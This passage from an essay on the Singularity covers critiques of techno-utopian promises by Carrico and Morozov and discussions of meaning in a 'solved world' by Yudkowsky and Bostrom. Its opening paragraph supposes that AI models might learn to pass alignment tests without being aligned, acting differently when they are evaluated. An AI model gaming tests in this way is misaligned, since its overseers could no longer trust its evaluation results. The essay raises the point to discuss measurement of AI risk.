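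A deeper problem, described by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests. Similarly, doctors would learn very little from a good result in a drug trial if patients could recognise the trial and pretend to be cured. This uncertainty helps explain Altman's call for a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become.

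### Religion and the escape from politics

Some critics object to the promise itself, regardless of whether AI can be aligned. The rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico called this kind of futurism "superlative". In his view, its supporters inflate ordinary hopes for better computers, medicine and manufacturing into superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, which resemble the powers that believers attribute to God. Hara Ra had earlier made a similar comparison, as a joke, about Yudkowsky's Powers on the Extropians list.

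The promise of the Singularity does resemble a religious one, since it includes beings greater than people, an end to death and a great change that its believers may live to see. But a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. People take both antibiotics and homeopathic remedies because they hope to get well, and only experiments show which of the two works. A promise in 1900 that doctors would soon save most dying children would also have sounded religious.

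Resemblance matters when it affects how carefully people check a belief. Someone who longs to escape death may accept a weak argument for immortality, and a close group of believers may not hear good objections. That is a reason to have people who don't share the hope check the argument, but not a reason to reject it, just as a doctor's wish to cure a patient doesn't prove that the treatment fails. The promise can also simply turn out to be wrong, as Kurzweil's forecasts about nanobots did.

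Carrico's political criticism is harder to answer. He argued that whether people have enough depends on how they share what exists, and that dreams of superabundance let people imagine no longer having to bargain with others who want different things. For example, the world already grows enough food for everyone, but hundreds of millions still go hungry because of war and poverty. Either better technology or a ceasefire could help them.

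The writer Evgeny Morozov made a related criticism of Silicon Valley in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He used "solutionism" for the habit of treating complicated social matters as neat problems with definite, computable answers. One of his examples was BinCam, a kitchen bin that photographed its contents and posted the pictures on Facebook to encourage recycling. It might have reduced waste, but it left open whether shame was a good way to change behaviour and whether manufacturers should use less packaging.

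Morozov's criticism applies well to a promise to end injustice but badly to malaria, because a child with malaria needs a drug that kills the parasites in her blood. Calling every technical remedy an escape from politics would be as mistaken as treating every political quarrel as a technical problem. The political danger is greater if people stop working on these quarrels because they expect a machine to end them, which is another version of Sandberg's charge of passivity.

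### If everything were solved

In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky asked whether life would be boring if people agreed, the machines were aligned and the promise came true. He thought that one lasting source of enjoyment was solving complex problems that are new to the solver. Solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time is fun, but solving the hundredth is mostly relaxing.

A more intelligent person gets bored with puzzles sooner because she sees that many are really the same. Yudkowsky argued that she also gains access to more new puzzles than she loses. Someone can describe at most 2ⁿ problems in n binary digits, so going from 20 digits to 30 raises the limit from about a million to about a billion. Most of those descriptions would be nonsense or minor variations, and the count doesn't measure how many would be worth anyone's time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no mathematical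 proof, but pointed out that people have more interesting problems than apes do.

Yudkowsky found kindness harder to preserve than curiosity. If nobody is ever in danger, nobody can save anyone's life. One person could still help another conquer a kingdom in the online game EverQuest, but this would be a real kindness only if failure would make the other person unhappy. People might therefore have to keep some "managed unhappiness", and he was not sure that they should. He did not mind losing the emotions that go with danger, and wrote that life has no less meaning for someone who is never afraid of snakes.

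The Fun Theory Sequence, a later series of essays, replaced this page. In it, Yudkowsky also worried that people might feel like minor characters in their own lives if far greater minds, even kind ones, made every important decision. If so, a good design would leave some problems for people to solve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same situation in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024). He assumed that people had developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, and asked what would be left. Losing paid work would be the smaller change, because people could spend their time exercising, studying or raising children. Bostrom called the larger change "deep redundancy". People would have no practical reason to do even these things if a pill gave the benefits of exercise, a machine put knowledge directly into the brain and a robot was a better parent.

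Bostrom thought that a good life could survive this. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole with a club, so a robot that carried it there would not help her. Other people can also create purposes that no machine can take over. For example, a man may want his daughter to sing at his birthday, and a better singer could not replace her.

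Nobody would keep malaria in the world to give doctors a purpose, and people with malaria would be the least likely to agree to it. Some readers may still find artificial purposes a poor substitute for the chance to cure a disease.
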